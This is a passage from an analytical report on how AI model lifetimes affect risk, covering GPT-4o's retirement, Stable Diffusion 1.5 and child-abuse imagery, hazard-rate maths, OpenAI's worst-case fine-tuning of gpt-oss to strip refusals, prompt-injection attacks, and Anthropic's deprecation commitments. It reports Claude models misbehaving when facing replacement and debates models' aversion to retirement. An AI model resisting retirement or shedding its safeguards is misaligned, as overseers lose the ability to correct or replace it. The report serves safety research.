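OpenAI planned to end GPT-4o's service in ChatGPT after about 15 months. It reversed that decision and kept the model available for another six months, roughly 40% longer, though for a much smaller group of users. Altman tied the length of the extension to demand, saying that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

The week before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in some instances fallen short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison's post quotes this acknowledgement and a comment by the researcher Casey Fiesler, who thought that a chatbot should be more careful with people who depend on it, but that losing it without warning could also hurt them. So there was a safety argument for bringing GPT-4o back for a while as well as one against.

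The decision to restore GPT-4o took about a day, which left little time for a new safety assessment. When OpenAI (2026) later explained why it had restored the model, it mentioned user feedback but no such assessment. It gave similar reasons for the final removal, saying that newer models now had the personality features users had asked for and that most usage had moved to them.

This matters for any safety standard that depends on a planned lifetime. A developer might accept a known weakness because the model will be gone in a few months. If users then persuade the developer to keep the model, the original judgement doesn't cover the longer deployment, but nothing automatically forces anyone to revisit it. The users who push for an extension may also include the people for whom the weakness is most dangerous. GPT-4o is only a partial example, because there is no public sign that OpenAI had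 approved it for a fixed period, but it does show how easily an end date can move when the developer alone controls it. A rule could treat each extension as a new release decision with its own review.

### Keeping or rebuilding GPT-4o elsewhere

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, people could still use it through other chat services that send requests to the model through the API. In August 2025 Willison predicted "a small but determined rush" of users to such services. It is unclear how many people switched. The August and November 2024 versions can still be used this way until 14 January 2027.

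A service of this kind uses OpenAI's own weights, so it preserves more of the model than an imitation would, but it may still feel different. OpenAI removed the chat version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API within days of removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the older dated versions come without ChatGPT's instructions and stored memories. A service can restore some of the familiar manner by writing similar instructions and importing a user's old conversations. Its protections may also be weaker. OpenAI has introduced age prediction in ChatGPT to identify users under 18, but another company's app need not have anything similar.

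Customers could also fine-tune the August 2024 version to behave more like the model they remembered, but those copies will stop working when the original does. The only recreation that would outlast January 2027 is an open-weight model trained to imitate saved GPT-4o conversations. It would have different weights and probably different abilities, but it could reproduce both the warmth and the sycophancy, and OpenAI could not withdraw it. By the definition of a model version, it would count as a new model with its own lifetime.

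Users can also transfer their attachment to a successor model. OpenAI used the complaints about losing GPT-4o to shape GPT-5.1, then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026. A user in the *Deprecation notice* thread objected that newer models had not fully preserved GPT-5.1's behaviour either, and asked for the model back.

### Whether an earlier retirement would have helped

One can reply that any harm GPT-4o did came from its design and weak safeguards, not from how long it was deployed. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update fits this view well. Training introduced the fault, the tests were not designed to catch it, and it affected users within days, sooner than any realistic schedule would have retired the model. The plaintiffs also base their claims on defective design and missing warnings, not on the model's age.

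A limit of one year from GPT-4o's launch would have removed it in May 2025, about a month into the period that the first eight lawsuits cover. If the allegations are true, replacing it then with a safer model might have prevented some of the later harm. But OpenAI would have had to build that replacement before it had learned much from the April failure. And if the limit had applied to each version separately, every major update would have started a new one-year period, so GPT-4o might never have reached the limit in ChatGPT, even though users saw one continuous product.

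Similar allegations may concern newer models. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Very few people still chose GPT-4o by then, so she was probably using another model.

The reply is less convincing for the period after August 2025, because by then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the model's weakness with delusion and dependency and had released a successor it considered better. Retiring GPT-4o sooner would not have fixed it, but people would have spent less time using a model with a fault OpenAI already knew about. Better safeguards could have reduced the same risk without taking the model away from anyone. OpenAI's main remedy after the April update was to add sycophancy tests to its release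 process. Those tests help with each new version, but they help people still using an old one only if OpenAI reruns them on that version and acts on the results.

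## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and weights that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could end GPT-4o's service because it controlled the servers, but nobody has that control over Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The New York company Runway published the model's weights in October 2022. Researchers later found links to images of child sexual abuse in the dataset behind it, and a child-safety group reported that it was the base model most popular with offenders. Runway took down the official page in August 2024, but more than a year later a single copy still had over two million downloads a month.

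### From release to removal

Runway developed Stable Diffusion with researchers at LMU Munich, using computing power donated by Stability AI. The first public version came out in August 2022. When Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face two months later, Stability AI called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked the site to remove it. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c asked both companies to explain their positions in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability AI withdrew its request. A quick removal might have limited the number of copies, but the companies were arguing about ownership, not safety. One commenter thought it was too late to restrict the model because people already knew how to switch off the safety filter in version 1.4.

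In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety non-profit Thorn, warned that people were using open image generators to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Six months later, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the public web. Stable Diffusion's developers had used parts of LAION-5B as training data. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material and found many hundreds of matches, as well as suspected new material that outside bodies then verified.

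The size of the problem is disputed. Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) reported more than 3,000 suspected items. LAION (2024), the non-profit that published the dataset, later checked it against more than 16 million fingerprints and removed 2,236 links, over half of which it thought were already dead. LAION calls this an upper bound, but that can hold only for material that child-protection bodies already knew about. An official at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told Forbes that where there is known material, there is certainly unknown material too.

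LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. Developers can train new models on the cleaned data, but this doesn't change the weights of models trained on the old data. Thiel's team expected the consequences of version 1.5's training to last "for some time to come". They recommended that distributors stop offering, "where feasible", models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures, Courthouse News reported.

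The official page stayed up for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Evan Harris and David Willner, who had been asking the companies why the model was still available, believed their questions had prompted the removal. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), they report that Hugging Face denied taking the model down. The timing fits their explanation, but Runway did not mention abuse in its statement.

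### Use after the official page disappeared

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face when Runway removed it, with over 6 million downloads in the previous month. A volunteer copy, listed on Hugging Face as *SD v1.5 community*, then took over much of the traffic. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads for the model, nearly three times as many as for Flux.1-Dev, a popular rival released in August 2024.

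| Date of count | What it covers | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's official page | over 6 million |
| Early 2025 | Version 1.5 on Hugging Face | over 3 million |
| April 2025 | Volunteer copy | 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | Volunteer copy | 2.36 million |

Downloads are only a rough guide to use, partly because software can fetch the weights automatically each time a server starts. The decline of about 60% is also hard to interpret. Some users may have moved to copies that the table leaves out. Others may have switched to newer models, and might have done so even if Runway had kept its page up.

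Other copies were still online in the summer of 2026. The uploader of one, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several major generations out of date and presents the copy as an archive.

### Evidence of misuse

The most direct evidence about version 1.5 comes from Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). Thorn found that, two years after its release, the model was still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. These offenders mostly used derivatives, which hobbyists and informal groups had made by training the model further on adult sexual material. Thorn does not give version 1.5's share of the total, so we cannot tell from its ranking how much abuse material would have disappeared if the model had.

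Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted 37,075 derivatives of the whole Stable Diffusion 1.x family that were labelled as sexually explicit on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They could not directly measure the creation of intimate images without consent, so they treated explicit use as a rough proxy. Many of the derivatives may have lawful uses.

Most of the alarming statistics are about image generators or generative AI in general:

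- The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. The reports cover other kinds of child exploitation as well as images.
- Thorn estimated that realistic AI-generated images made up about 1% of the abuse files shared in a sample of offender communities. That share stayed roughly stable between its two analyses, but the proportion of the AI images that looked realistic rose from 66% to 82.8%.
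- Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai for depicting identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads in total. In a closer analysis of about 2,000 such models, 96% depicted women.

None of these figures can be attributed to version 1.5 specifically. Hawkins and colleagues also classified 7.3% of Stable Diffusion derivatives as intended for deepfakes of real people, compared with 29% of derivatives of the newer Flux. The two families' deepfake derivatives had similar download totals on Civitai, although Flux had been available for only a few months. Some misuse had therefore moved to a newer model while version 1.5 remained popular with offenders. Removing every copy of version 1.5 would have prevented only its marginal risk, meaning the harm that its users could not have caused by other means.

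### Why a safer successor did not replace it

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, a month after version 1.5. It had filtered adult content out of the training data for 2.0, and the filtering seems to have worked. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images using three terms and found 128 results for version 2.x and at least 179,345 for 1.x. Only 186 derivatives of 2.x were labeled as explicit. The two versions also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

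Many users disliked the new version. Reddit users quoted by Kamachee and colleagues complained that it was "heavily censored" and also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. So the filtered model was worse for some people who had no interest in explicit images.

The ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report imply that the Stable Diffusion 1.x family had roughly 76,000 derivatives not labeled as explicit, around 80 times as many as the 2.x family, which had about 930. Many of these derivatives are add-ons, small files that adjust a particular model's weights to produce, say, a certain drawing style. Add-ons made for version 1.5 do not generally work with 2.0, so users who switched had to give up a large collection of free tools, and each new add-on for the old version gave them another reason to stay.

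They could also run the old version easily. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists desktop programs that run it on a user's own computer, and Hugging Face has a version converted for Apple's chips. Once the file is downloaded, the user needs no account or internet connection, and no company can see what they make. Stable Diffusion users could therefore ignore the replacement, whereas GPT-4o users had to persuade OpenAI to bring their model back.

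They may also have influenced its developer. Stability AI released another successor, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues think the company had gone back to training on explicit content after the complaints, though it did not say so in its technical report. Civitai returned more than 300,000 explicit search results for SDXL. If their reading is right, the old version's availability made it harder to sell a safer one, because users could always compare the two.

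### What still works after release

A user in the Hugging Face thread quoted the licence's grant of a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy and distribute the model and anything derived from it. Runway could stop distributing version 1.5 but could not withdraw permission from people who followed the terms. The licence also restricts how the model may be used, but Kamachee and colleagues consider such restrictions effectively unenforceable for open weights. A developer cannot see who breaks them, and a contract is unlikely to deter someone willing to make abuse material.

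Websites can delist a model, meaning they stop offering it for download. Thiel hoped this would make version 1.5 disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. That would have required the big sites to act together. In November 2024, Thorn saw no sign that Civitai or the software site GitHub had followed Runway in removing the model. Civitai had told Harris and Willner that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if it saw evidence of misuse.

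A later case shows both the value of delisting and its limits. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the trade in non-consensual sexual images. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

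Kamachee and colleagues still think that extra effort deters people, especially since many of those who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite piracy research in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is reasonable for teenagers looking for an easy app, but weaker for the offenders Thorn describes, who are often technically skilled and highly motivated, and who probably saved their own copies long ago.

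Laws can target people and companies instead of model files. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images distributed without consent, whichever model produced them. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites offering AI-generated nudes. In early 2025, police made dozens of arrests linked to one international community sharing AI-generated abuse material. These measures work equally well against old and new models, but the authorities must first discover the offence, which is difficult when someone makes images at home and never shares them.

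An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make illegal deepfakes. If people have already downloaded the model, a lawsuit might produce compensation but could not add the missing safeguards to their copies. Its main safety benefit would be to make developers more careful about the next release.

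Even careful developers have limited control over what happens after a model's release. Thorn thinks better data filtering by the makers of version 1.5 would probably have achieved little unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had been equally careful. Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic because a filtered model takes more effort to misuse. The small number of explicit derivatives of 2.x supports their view, but 2.x competed with an unfiltered model that was easy to get. Without version 1.5, people might have put much more work into retraining 2.0.

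### What permanent access is good for

The same permanence also has benefits. A researcher who used version 1.5 in 2022 can rerun the experiment on identical weights today, which is impossible with many retired hosted models. Outsiders can test the model for bias, study how it stores images from its training data and try out methods for removing dangerous abilities, without asking a company that may dislike the results. Artists and small businesses can keep using the same tools for as long as their computers run them, with no 60-day deadline to move to a replacement.

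Openness also helped to expose the problem with the training data. According to Forbes, the Stanford researchers concentrated on Stable Diffusion because it was a large open model with disclosed training data. Other companies' secret datasets may have contained similar images. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect and correct them. This supports publishing training data, though, and many open-weight models are released without it. Thiel could have tested what version 1.5 could produce with the weights alone, but he could not have searched the images it had learned from.

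Some of these benefits do not require unrestricted downloads. LAION requires users to state their affiliation and accept its terms before they can download its cleaned research datasets. A host could offer old weights to researchers in the same way. That would preserve reproducibility, but it would not help artists who want to keep working without asking permission. It would also come too late to stop others from getting a model as widely copied as version 1.5.

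### A lifetime without an end date

An assessor cannot usefully forecast when an open model will become impossible to use, but could estimate its period of material use, the time during which enough people use it to matter for the harm in question. This requires choosing a cut-off. As an illustration, material use could be said to end when monthly downloads fall below a tenth of their August 2024 level. If version 1.5's downloads keep declining at their average rate between August 2024 and November 2025, they will reach that level around September 2027, five years after release. A cut-off of one hundredth moves the date to about October 2030, so the choice of cut-off alone adds three years. Both forecasts are weakly supported because they rest on two data points from different pages.

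Total downloads may also be the wrong measure. If most artists stopped using the model while offenders continued, downloads would fall below any sensible cut-off but the harm would be largely unchanged. For child sexual abuse material, the relevant period lasts as long as offenders rely on the model, which groups such as Thorn can observe only partially. That period should include use of derivatives. Each derivative is technically a new model version, but offenders mostly used version 1.5 through derivatives, so counting only use of the original weights would miss most of what Thorn was worried about.

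This would have been hard to predict in October 2022. A filtered successor was a month away and image generators were improving quickly, so an assessor could reasonably have expected version 1.5 to be obsolete within a year. Its popularity depended on what thousands of strangers built for it and how much they disliked the replacement. A developer planning an open release today could look at how long earlier open models stayed popular, but would be wise to base its estimate on the long-lived ones, because no one can recall the weights if the model stays in use longer than expected.

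## Whether an unchanged model becomes more or less dangerous with age

Staying in use for a long time, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 has, adds much to a model's lifetime risk only if the model remains dangerous throughout, which is an assumption built into the constant-rate formula. While a model's weights stay the same, attackers learn new techniques, defenders fix old weaknesses, users leave and stronger models appear. Some of these changes raise the hazard rate and others lower it, and the net effect depends on the harm.

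### Adding up a changing rate

If h(t) is the hazard rate t years after release, the lifetime risk depends on the area under its curve, which statisticians call the cumulative hazard:

H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

P(T) = 1 − exp(−H(T))

With a constant rate the area is a rectangle, rate × T, which gives back the earlier formula.

Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year, the same invented figure as before, and halves every year. Then h(t) = 0.1% × 2^(−t), and the area is

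H(T) = (0.1% / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. As T grows, the second bracket approaches 1, so the lifetime risk never exceeds about 0.14%, even if people use the model forever. Half of that risk falls in the first year and a quarter in the second.

If the rate doubles every year instead, the area is

H(T) = (0.1% / ln 2) × (2^T − 1)

After three years the second bracket equals 7, and the risk is about 1.0%.

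| Deployment lifetime | Rate halves every year | Rate stays at 0.1% | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| 3 years | 0.13% | 0.30% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 0.14% | 1.0% | 77% |
| No end date | 0.14% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

The 77% figure only illustrates how doubling works, since it is hard to believe that a real rate would double ten times in a row. The three-year row is more useful. If the rate doubles each year, retiring the model after one year instead of three avoids about six sevenths of the risk. If the rate halves each year, a model that nobody can ever withdraw has only twice the lifetime risk of one that its provider retires after a year.

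A falling rate limits long-run risk only if it falls quickly and keeps falling. If the rate halves each year but levels off at 0.01% a year, perhaps because a small group of determined offenders never stops using the model, the risk over 50 years is about 0.63%, and most of that comes from the steady 0.01%.

A rise followed by a fall may be more realistic than either pure case. Suppose the rate doubles each year for two years, as people learn to exploit the model, and then halves each year as better models replace it. The total over unlimited time is again about 1.0%, but only a seventh of it falls in the first year. A provider could avoid most of this risk by retiring the model after a year, but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

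The estimated rate can also fall because time passes without an accident. In the earlier example, testers estimated a 1% chance that a model had a hidden ability that would cause the harm at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without the harm, that chance drops to about 0.37%, and the estimated hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.037% a year. The estimate falls because the testers have learned more about the model, which is no safer than before. Those ten years are weaker evidence if someone then invents a technique that changes what the model can do.

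### How old weights can gain new abilities

Post-training enhancements make an existing model more capable without repeating its expensive initial training. They include better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and cheap fine-tuning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) tried to put many such techniques on one scale, called the compute-equivalent gain.

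The gain from an enhancement is C′/C, where C is the computing used to train the original model and C′ is an estimate of the computing that initial training alone would have needed to match the enhanced model's performance. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

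| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computing | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | about 10 times higher |
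| Software that runs the model as an agent | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | about 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the initial training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model, and some of them will try things the developer never thought of.

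These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers rather than running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one test also doesn't mean that a model has improved in general. The figures are three years old, and developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so a new model has less left to gain from these techniques than GPT-3 did.

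Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI capabilities increasingly improve through techniques applied after initial training. For cyberattacks, the most important addition may be software that lets a model chain many steps together. After analysing attackers' use of its models, Anthropic predicted that such software will increasingly set the most dangerous attackers apart from the rest. Anyone can connect new software of this kind to old weights.

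People also keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks of one type, in which the attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Developers' own figures showed these attacks succeeding less often against newer models, but attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. An old model doesn't benefit from that progress unless its provider adds filters around it. If newer models become harder to trick, an old hosted model may become the easiest target.

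Cheaper computing raises the rate more slowly. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the risk from maliciously modified ones. But a model's size never changes after release, so more attackers can afford to modify it as prices fall. If, for illustration, the price of computing halved every two years, a modification that costs $1 million at release would cost about $30,000 ten years later.

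### Testing gpt-oss for what others might do to it

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to anticipate some of these changes. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

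Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing that could retrain the model but could not build one of that quality from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

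After the biology training, the modified version did better than human experts on one set of questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, it was one point better on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. With web browsing, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model.

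The hacking version scored slightly higher on professional-level security puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after modification.

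Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI answered the second question by comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. The researchers had not modified these models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and therefore overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. They judged the added risk to be small but not zero.

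This was a better forecast of how dangerous gpt-oss might become than testing only the released version. A large budget also helps account for some of the effect of falling prices, because a hobbyist may later be able to afford a modification that only a rich team can afford today. But even a well-funded test can't include techniques that nobody has invented. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model and acknowledged that more elaborate software had helped in other studies. Such software might compensate for some of the failures they saw in the model, such as losing track of time. One way to find out would be to rerun the 2025 tests on the same weights each year with the best software then available. Any rise in the score would directly measure how much more capable the unchanged model had become.

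### Better defences, fewer users and stronger rivals

Better defences can stop attacks that once worked. If a model can only find a certain kind of software flaw, its hazard rate falls as companies repair those flaws. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued repairs at record rates in the summer of 2026. But in the same article, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. New AI tools can help both sides, so defences don't automatically catch up with an old model.

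A shrinking audience, like GPT-4o's, makes harms from ordinary conversations less frequent, but it does much less to prevent harms that need only one capable attacker.

A stronger model can also make an old one redundant. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

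Someone who could freely use either Astra model to break into a network like this would have little reason to use GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model still has some use against easier targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of the challenges at each of the three lower difficulty levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% at those levels. Neither model solved any at the top level.

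But few attackers can use the Astra models freely. The AI Security Institute switched off their safeguards for the test, and OpenAI leaves them on for the public. An old open-weight model with its safeguards removed may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a far stronger model that refuses to help. The old model becomes redundant only when a stronger one is equally easy to misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds, people could download an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2027.

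The NCSC's evidence from real attacks points to a different limit on redundancy. In November 2026 the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Security professionals originally designed this software to test their own defences. One such program was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

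The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency said that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So a model can be useful to a criminal without being the strongest available, as long as it is good enough to find a forgotten password or an unprotected server and cheap enough to run thousands of times. The attack software also shows how existing models can become more dangerous without their weights changing.

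The NCSC did not say how old the open models were, so its report can't show that older models, such as those from 2023, are still causing harm. Criminals may instead be switching to each new open model as it appears. The two UK findings are still fairly consistent, because an old model may be useless against a well-defended network but remain a threat to a badly maintained one, and many networks are badly maintained. The hazard rate for break-ins to well-defended networks can fall steeply while the rate for badly maintained ones barely changes, or even rises as attack software improves.

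### When every release looks harmless beside the last

Developers can also use redundancy to justify a new release. If a model adds almost nothing to what people can already download, publishing it seems to do little harm, however long it stays available. This was part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. It is a good argument for a single release, because withholding a model does not make anyone safer if an equally dangerous one is already available.

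If every developer judges a new release only by how much risk it adds to existing models, the total risk can still grow large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that freely available models together create a risk of 0.1% a year, and that developers accept a release if it raises this risk by no more than a tenth of its current level. After 24 releases that each raise it by a tenth, the risk is about 1% a year, nearly ten times higher, although every release passed the test. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without any single large step, so they advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk too.

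Developers can also all use this comparison to justify their releases at the same time. If two developers have equally dangerous models ready in the same month, each can say that its own release adds no danger because the other is about to publish. Each claim is true if the other developer goes ahead, but the public would be safer if neither did.

Longer deployment makes this worse. When a company retires a hosted model, the level of risk that everyone else compares against can fall, but open-weight releases can only raise that level because old models remain available for comparison forever. A decision made under competitive pressure one year therefore becomes part of the excuse for later decisions.

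The developer's choice of comparison model also matters. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it could withdraw or put behind stronger safeguards at any time. Being no more dangerous than o3 is therefore much less reassuring about gpt-oss's tenth year than about its first. The three open models are a fairer comparison over a long period because, as with gpt-oss, nobody can withdraw them.

A simple improvement would be to use a fixed reference point. A developer could compare each new model with what was freely available on a certain date, as well as with last month's release, or it could set a limit on absolute risk that applies however the model compares with others. Tse and colleagues recommend a milder step, which is for developers to check regularly whether the accumulated trend should change their threshold for release. The drawback of a fixed limit is that once other developers have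 passed it, a careful developer who stays below it gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm, unless the others agree to the same limit.

The public is no safer when an old model's marginal risk falls because something at least as dangerous is now available, so redundancy is an uncomfortable thing to rely on. If governments or developers later stopped the release of stronger open models, which many people worried about safety would welcome, the old model would remain the best tool available and its marginal risk would stop falling.

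### Which harms fade

The hazard rate is most likely to fall for attacks on well-defended computer systems, because defenders repair known flaws and serious attackers move to stronger models. It could still rise for the first year or two, as people build better software around the model and hardware gets cheaper. Attacks on neglected systems should decline more slowly, since they depend on how many organisations neglect basic maintenance.

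Total harm from ordinary use, such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions, should fall as people stop using the model. But the harm to each person who stays won't necessarily fall, as with GPT-4o.

Help with biological weapons is harder to judge. A laboratory method that works today will still work in twenty years. The danger would fall if countries got better at blocking the steps that no chatbot can perform. Tse and colleagues mention one possible defence, which is to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Without such measures, the old model's absolute risk could stay level, or rise as later techniques draw more capability out of it, even while newer models reduce its marginal risk.

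The use of AI models to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented shows the least sign of becoming less dangerous as the models age. An image generator that could make humiliating images in 2022 can still make them, and no software update protects the victim. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues described modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse material. Stronger models do not necessarily displace them, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. For this harm, each extra year of use probably adds about as much risk as the year before.

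## Anthropic's retirement commitments and the risk that outlasts a model

Even when a harm does not fade as a model ages, a provider that hosts the model can reduce the risk by withdrawing it. Some of the risk remains after retirement, though, and the replacement brings its own risks. Anthropic has published more than most developers about what it keeps after retiring a model, and why.

### What Anthropic has promised

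In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic can therefore put an old model back into service.

When Anthropic deprecates a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use. The company records the answers, including any preferences about future models, but does not promise to act on them.

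Anthropic gives four reasons for these steps. In safety tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Retirement also takes a model away from users who value it and makes older models harder to study. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

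Anthropic tried out the interview on the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for users changing models.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The following month Anthropic said, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that all paying users of its claude.ai app could keep using the model despite its retirement. Other customers could request API access, and the company intended to approve requests liberally.

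Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, because the model had said in its interview that it would like to keep sharing its "musings". The company planned to post a weekly essay for at least three months, reviewing but not editing each one. It made no such promise for other models. It also warned that interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, since the answers can depend on the setting and on whether the model believes the interview is genuine.

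Some critics think these steps do not go far enough. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that retiring models makes it harder to get later ones to behave as their developers intend. The essay is an unfinished draft written on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that had not reviewed it. According to the group's data, newer models are much less averse to retirement than older ones. Starlight suspects they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. But Anthropic has said it wants to train models to relate to retirement more positively, so the data could also mean the training is working.

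If Starlight is right, each retirement carries its own safety risk, and a policy of short lifetimes would mean taking that risk more often. There is too little evidence to estimate how large the risk is.

### What ends and what remains

Retirement stops new use through the provider, but several other sources of risk remain.

| Source of risk | After retirement | What could still reduce the risk |
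|---|---|---|
| New requests through the provider | Stop | Nothing more is needed |
| Other cloud platforms and dedicated capacity | May continue | Agreements with those companies and customers |
| Harm already done | Remains | Treatment, repairs or compensation |
| Stored weights | A thief could take them, or the provider could serve them again | Better security, or deletion |
| Text, code and images the model produced | Stay in circulation | Finding and correcting them one by one |
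| Models trained on those outputs | Keep working | Decisions by their own developers |
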